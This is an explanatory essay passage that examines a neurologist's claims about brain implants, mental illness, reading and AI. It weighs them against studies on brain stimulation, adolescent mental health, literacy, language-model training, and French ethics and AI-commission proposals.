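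Impulse-control problems are harder to blame on the device. Some patients begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively after the operation, but the dopamine drugs that treat Parkinson's disease can cause the same behaviour, and stimulation usually lets doctors lower the dose. Lhommée and colleagues (2018) studied 251 patients randomly assigned to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. After two years, such behaviour had decreased on average in the stimulation group and increased in the group on drugs alone.

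These findings show that stimulating the wrong place can cause a mental disorder, but not that extra power can, because a stimulator for Parkinson's disease gives the patient no new ability. Godfroid (2020), writing from experience as a psychiatrist in a general hospital, describes something closer to Gaillard's idea. Some people with diabetes wear a sensor under the skin that sends their blood sugar readings to a phone, and check them so constantly that they develop obsessive anxiety or hypochondria. Their problem comes from the new ability the sensor gives them. Godfroid's account does not establish how often this happens.

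### Fibre-optic internet in Spain

Gaillard's other evidence concerns phones and computers. He told Premer that anxiety and depression had doubled in ten years among people aged 12 to 25, and that the human brain had changed little since people were hunter-gatherers. He cited a strong correlation in Spain between the arrival of high-speed fibre in each region and worsening mental health among young people. He said there was no incontestable proof that phones and computers were the cause, and listed other possible causes, including ultra-processed food and fear of war.

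The study that best fits his description is by Arenas-Arroyo, Fernández-Kranz and Nollenberger (2022). Fibre reached Spanish provinces at different times, so the economists could compare changes in adolescent hospital cases between provinces that got it early and those that got it late. Mental health problems increased among girls as fibre spread, with no significant effect on boys. Girls also spent less time sleeping, doing homework and seeing family and friends.

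This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation, since teenagers' unhappiness does not determine when a company lays cable. The conclusion could still be wrong if something else harmful to girls spread through the provinces in the same order. Gaillard is therefore right to be cautious, though he somewhat understates the strength of the study.

For him, the best demonstration is that people feel better when they disconnect. Allcott and colleagues (2020) tested this by paying randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a real but very small gain. In any case, the experience of a girl who sleeps less because she is online tells us little about what an implant would do, since she is not suffering from an excess of brain power.

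### From patients to healthy users

Engineers may not have to trade stability for power, even if evolution did. Natural selection can keep a gene that harms some people because it benefits others, and it cannot redesign the brain from scratch. A company can test an implant, correct it and switch it off. Much of the added power can also stay outside the brain, as it does with calculators, which have no known link to psychosis. Gaillard's best reply is that the brain still has to take in whatever the device sends it, using circuits that evolved for other purposes. The mania cases show how easily a current can upset those circuits. This reply is much stronger for devices that stimulate the brain, particularly near the circuits for mood, than for those that only record from it.

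Evidence from patients is also a limited guide to what would happen to healthy people. Parkinson's disease and its drugs both affect mood, so healthy users might have fewer problems. But patients usually undergo psychiatric screening before surgery and see specialists regularly afterwards, which customers might not. CCNE notes that changes in mood or behaviour can be hard to spot even in hospital patients, and urges doctors to listen to relatives as well. Customers also might not complain about changes they enjoy. Synofzik and colleagues (2012) described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator made him feel so good that he asked his doctors to leave it set higher than they thought safe.

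The trials under way are too small to show whether implants raise the risk of psychosis. Jongsma and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a group of fifty people with implants would have one case in about 75 years. If implants made psychosis ten times as common, researchers might still wait seven years for the first case. There is no sign of an epidemic so far, but in such a small group that is no reassurance.

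Technology in the brain does not always make the mind less stable, since some devices treat mental illness, as deep brain stimulation does in severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Gaillard could fairly answer that treatment brings a disturbed circuit closer to normal, while enhancement would move a normal one away from its usual state. He could add that his forecast concerns new cases, which may increase even as treatment improves. But if implants ever relieved schizophrenia, as Musk hopes, fewer people could be living with serious mental illness even if enhancement made some healthy users ill.

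## Reading as preparation, and the limits he sets on transhumanism

Gaillard expects augmentation to make many people mentally ill, yet he wants people to get the best out of the new technology. He hopes reading can prepare them for it.

### The central hypothesis

Gaillard told Le Quotidien du Médecin that writing augmented every human being with the knowledge of all the others. He counts reading as the first hybridisation, because readers take in what other people have stored in books, and proposes that it may prepare people for the technological one. Ory describes this as a hope that readers will avoid some of the mistakes ahead.

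Gaillard judges reading a great success but acknowledges that it has dangers. He mentions Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who kills herself after trying to live as if she were in a romantic novel, and Don Quixote, who reads so many tales of chivalry that he attacks windmills. He also mentions the novelist Daniel Pennac's joke about "textually transmitted diseases". Bovary and Quixote are fictional, so they don't show how often books do harm, but they resemble the patients Gaillard fears implants will produce, because both confuse what they imagine with what is real.

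He did not explain to the newspaper how reading would prepare people. He may mean only that it is a precedent, since human brains absorbed one demanding invention and may absorb another. That is encouraging, but it does not show people how to prepare. Or he may mean that reading is a kind of training. Readers believe in a made-up world for a few hours and then return from it, and this practice might help them keep a better hold on reality when a device alters their mood or perception.

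Researchers could test the training version of Gaillard's claim now. Many thousands of people with Parkinson's disease have brain stimulators, and a few of them become manic. If he is right, habitual readers should become manic less often than other patients with the same education and electrode position. There seems to be no such study.

In one narrow sense, reading certainly prepares people for implants. The systems that decode handwriting or typing need a user who can spell.

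### The 2006 reading study

Gaillard's own research bears on the hypothesis. In 2006 he, Naccache and colleagues described a patient with epilepsy who was about to have a small piece of cortex removed from the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back. The patient read normally before the operation. Brain scans showed that separate patches of cortex responded most to words, faces, houses and tools. Electrodes that doctors had placed in the brain to locate the seizures picked up a rapid response to written words, even when the words appeared too briefly for the patient to notice.

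The surgeons then removed tissue that overlapped with the word patch. Afterwards the patient read slowly and needed more time for longer words, a sign of working through them letter by letter. The patient had no difficulty with faces or objects. In new scans, only the response to words had disappeared.

A scan can show that an area is active during reading, but not that reading depends on it. Comparing the same person before and after the operation gives much stronger evidence. This is only one case, but neurologists have known since the nineteenth century that strokes in this part of the brain can destroy fluent reading.

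The result gives Gaillard's vocabulary some physical basis. Writing was invented only about 5,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have produced a brain area for it, so the patch must acquire its role when a person learns to read. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) found signs of this when they scanned the brains of 63 adults, some of whom had never learned to read or had learned only as adults. In better readers, the area responded more strongly to written words and slightly less to faces.

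But a brain that has adapted to letters will not necessarily adapt more easily to electrodes. The 2006 study is a reason for some caution, because the patient lost fluent reading but kept the other abilities the team tested. A circuit this specialised is unlikely to prepare people for new technology in general. If reading does prepare them, it probably does so through the knowledge and habits they get from books.

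### Whether ChatGPT became intelligent by reading

Gaillard also cites AI as evidence. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that ChatGPT became intelligent when an artificial neural network was exposed to millions of pages of text. He said that reading had produced this intelligence, though millions of images might have done so instead. He called this the most powerful demonstration so far of what reading does to a brain.

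He is right about the first stage of training. Developers feed the network a passage, the network predicts the next word or word fragment, and a program adjusts the network's connections to make the correct answer more likely next time. But "millions of pages" is far too low, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, or more than twenty billion pages. Someone who read a book every day for eighty years would read less than a thousandth of that.

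A network trained only in this way continues a text well but often answers questions badly. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI therefore trained one further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of its output. Raters preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had only learned to predict text. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems, reinforcing whatever led to a correct answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this kind of training raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Many current models also learn from images. These systems start by learning from text, but much of their ability comes from later exercises and feedback.

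The inference from neural networks to human brains is weaker. Children talk and reason before they can read, and adults who never learned to read run farms and businesses. A language model starts with no knowledge and learns only from what its developers give it. Its success shows how much of human knowledge people have written down, but it shows little about how reading affects someone who can already think.

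A twin study by Ritchie, Bates and Plomin (2015) is better evidence for Gaillard. It followed 1,890 pairs of identical twins from age 7 to 16. The twin who read better at one age tended to do better on later intelligence tests, including nonverbal ones. Genes and a shared home cannot explain a difference between identical twins, although a better teacher or an illness might. So reading probably makes people somewhat more intelligent, but this is a much smaller claim than saying that reading made them intelligent in the first place.

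### Closing a book and removing an implant

Reading takes years to learn, and societies took far longer to get used to it. Until the twentieth century, most of the world's adults could not read. In the meantime, people founded schools and libraries and worked out laws on libel and copyright. Implants could spread within a few decades, but they also take practice, as people with cochlear implants and typing implants have found.

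The more serious difference is that reading is easier to stop. A reader can doubt a page, go back over it or close the book. Someone who regrets having an implant can perhaps switch it off, but needs another operation to remove it. Gaillard could reply that literacy is permanent too. Fluent readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it, which is why they hesitate when asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" written in green. But literacy involves no implanted hardware, so readers don't depend on a manufacturer for spare parts.

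The analogy also fits some devices better than others. An implant that only records is rather like a pen, since the user decides what to express. A stimulator changes brain activity directly, so its user has no text to question. Any critical habits people learn from books will therefore help least with stimulators, the devices most likely to disturb their minds.

### A body rather than a soul

Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, and some hope to leave the body behind by copying the mind into a computer. Gaillard told Le Quotidien du Médecin that there was a real risk of drifting into a "disembodied" transhumanism. He said medicine has to preserve the link with the body and with human vulnerability. Ory quotes the book as saying that the problem with AI is "not the absence of a soul but the absence of a body".

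Nobody is close to copying a mind. The CCNE points out that the brain does not work like a computer and, on present knowledge, sees no way to download memories or thoughts. Gaillard's objection is about what people should value, and there is a good argument for it. Hunger, pain and the prospect of death give people reasons to care about what happens to them, while a machine can describe all three without having anything at stake. A transhumanist could answer that the body is also the source of disease, and that someone with ALS may have little reason to defend its limits.

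The formula is hard to reconcile with his account of ChatGPT, which he says became intelligent without a body. He must therefore think that a body is necessary for something other than intelligence, and his remarks about doctors suggest what that is. He accepts that AI can simulate empathy very convincingly. Ayers and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this when they asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum. The health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 5% of the doctors', though the doctors were volunteers writing in their spare time. Gaillard maintains that a good doctor does more than this, by meeting the patient in person and helping to make a coherent story of a life. The study compared only written answers, so it cannot settle whether he is right.

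He thinks medical schools teach this badly, and blames multiple-choice examinations. Students pick up isolated facts without learning to rank them, although some causes of chest pain are far more urgent than others. He would largely abolish these examinations, bring novels and even television series into the training, and teach students to write proper case notes again. He argues that doctors organise their thinking by writing notes, and that AI will have only those notes to work from. The benefit of fiction may be modest. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved people's understanding of others by about 0.15 standard deviations.

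### What the ethics committees would forbid

Gaillard did not name any device or use he would prohibit when he spoke to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The limits he sets concern outlook and education. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the two national ethics committees went much further. They want to ban implants for anything except validated medical purposes, because they consider the benefit to healthy people very uncertain at best. They would classify devices that stimulate the brain through the skull as medical equipment, regardless of how sellers describe them. Children and adolescents could use neurotechnology only for treatment or research, and not at school or in games. The committees would also ban systems that turn brain activity into bets, purchases or financial transactions, where a decoding error or a passing impulse could be expensive.

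They would treat all brain data as sensitive personal data that might identify someone directly, and would prefer the device to process it without sending it elsewhere. Companies could not use it to target advertising or feed any recommendation algorithm. An employer who used it to hire, promote or dismiss staff would be guilty of discrimination.

The committees ask that consent be based on simple, clear information and that patients explicitly agree to any secondary use of their brain data. They admit that this has limits, because scientists often do not know exactly what a recording means or how stimulating one region will affect others. If Gaillard's forecast is correct, consent is even harder for healthy volunteers, who cannot properly weigh the risk of mental illness from an implant because nobody can yet say how likely it is.

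Gaillard and the committees share one practical concern, that a device's manufacturer may go out of business. The committees want procedures to help patients when this happens, and research into how losing each type of device affects people after long use. But Gaillard did not discuss consent or the ownership of brain data with Le Quotidien du Médecin, and Ory mentions neither in his account of the book.

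A ban would also address Gaillard's fear more directly than reading does. If extra power makes healthy brains ill, the obvious precaution is to wait for long experience with patients before implanting healthy people. French customers could still have the operation abroad. The ban is not yet law. France has no act devoted to neurotechnology, although a 2021 law allows the government to prohibit equipment that changes brain activity and seriously endangers health. The committees want parliament to take up the subject when it next revises the bioethics law.

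### Delegated thinking and the commission of 2026

The ethics committees did not cover technology that reaches the brain through the senses, such as telephones and chatbots. Gaillard has addressed it as co-chair of the commission on generative AI, alongside the psychiatrist Amine Benyamina and the computer scientist Serena Villata. The commission's 18 recommendations are the closest he has come to a policy for weak hybridisation, though nine people produced them jointly.

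The commission warns of a growing "cognitive debt" as people delegate reflection, self-expression and decisions to AI, according to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher*. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the commission proposes teaching people about AI from an early age, so that they can use it well and keep their critical judgement. Most of the other proposals target companies. Independent experts would assess AI systems before and after they go on sale, and approved researchers would have access to data on how companies train them, how people use them and how they make money, according to Blick.

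The commission's proposals, which have no legal force so far, also include strict limits on flattery and on features that make a chatbot seem human. Gaillard told the news agency AFP that such features encourage an emotional relationship with a system that is always available and designed only to keep the user online, and that this relationship may replace human contact. The human-like features would be off by default, and users could see what a system had inferred about them, according to Lui's *Édito IA : la flatterie des chatbots, un modèle d'affaires* (2026).

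The commission holds that the burden of protection should not fall on users or their families. This usefully corrects the reading hypothesis, which leaves much of the preparation to the individual. A fourteen-year-old who reads novels will still struggle to resist a product that a company has designed to be hard to put down.

The commission cites MIT researchers for the claim that using chatbots to write reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people writing essays, and found connections between brain regions up to 55% weaker in those using ChatGPT than in those writing unaided. People who do less of the writing can be expected to show less of the associated brain activity, so the figure does not mean that they lost 55% of any ability.

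Teachers have the same worry. Jourdin (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, describes the fear, raised in an MIT report, that students will get used to handing over the effort that learning requires. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower when both groups took an examination without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. These results support both Gaillard's warning that people do not acquire the skills they delegate and the commission's emphasis on design.

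Gaillard's rule for doctors is to learn first and use AI afterwards, just as developers train an AI system before putting it into service. Learning first may not be enough to maintain a skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the specialists worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the AI was introduced. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall, but these doctors had learned the skill thoroughly before using AI, so they may also have needed to keep practising without it.
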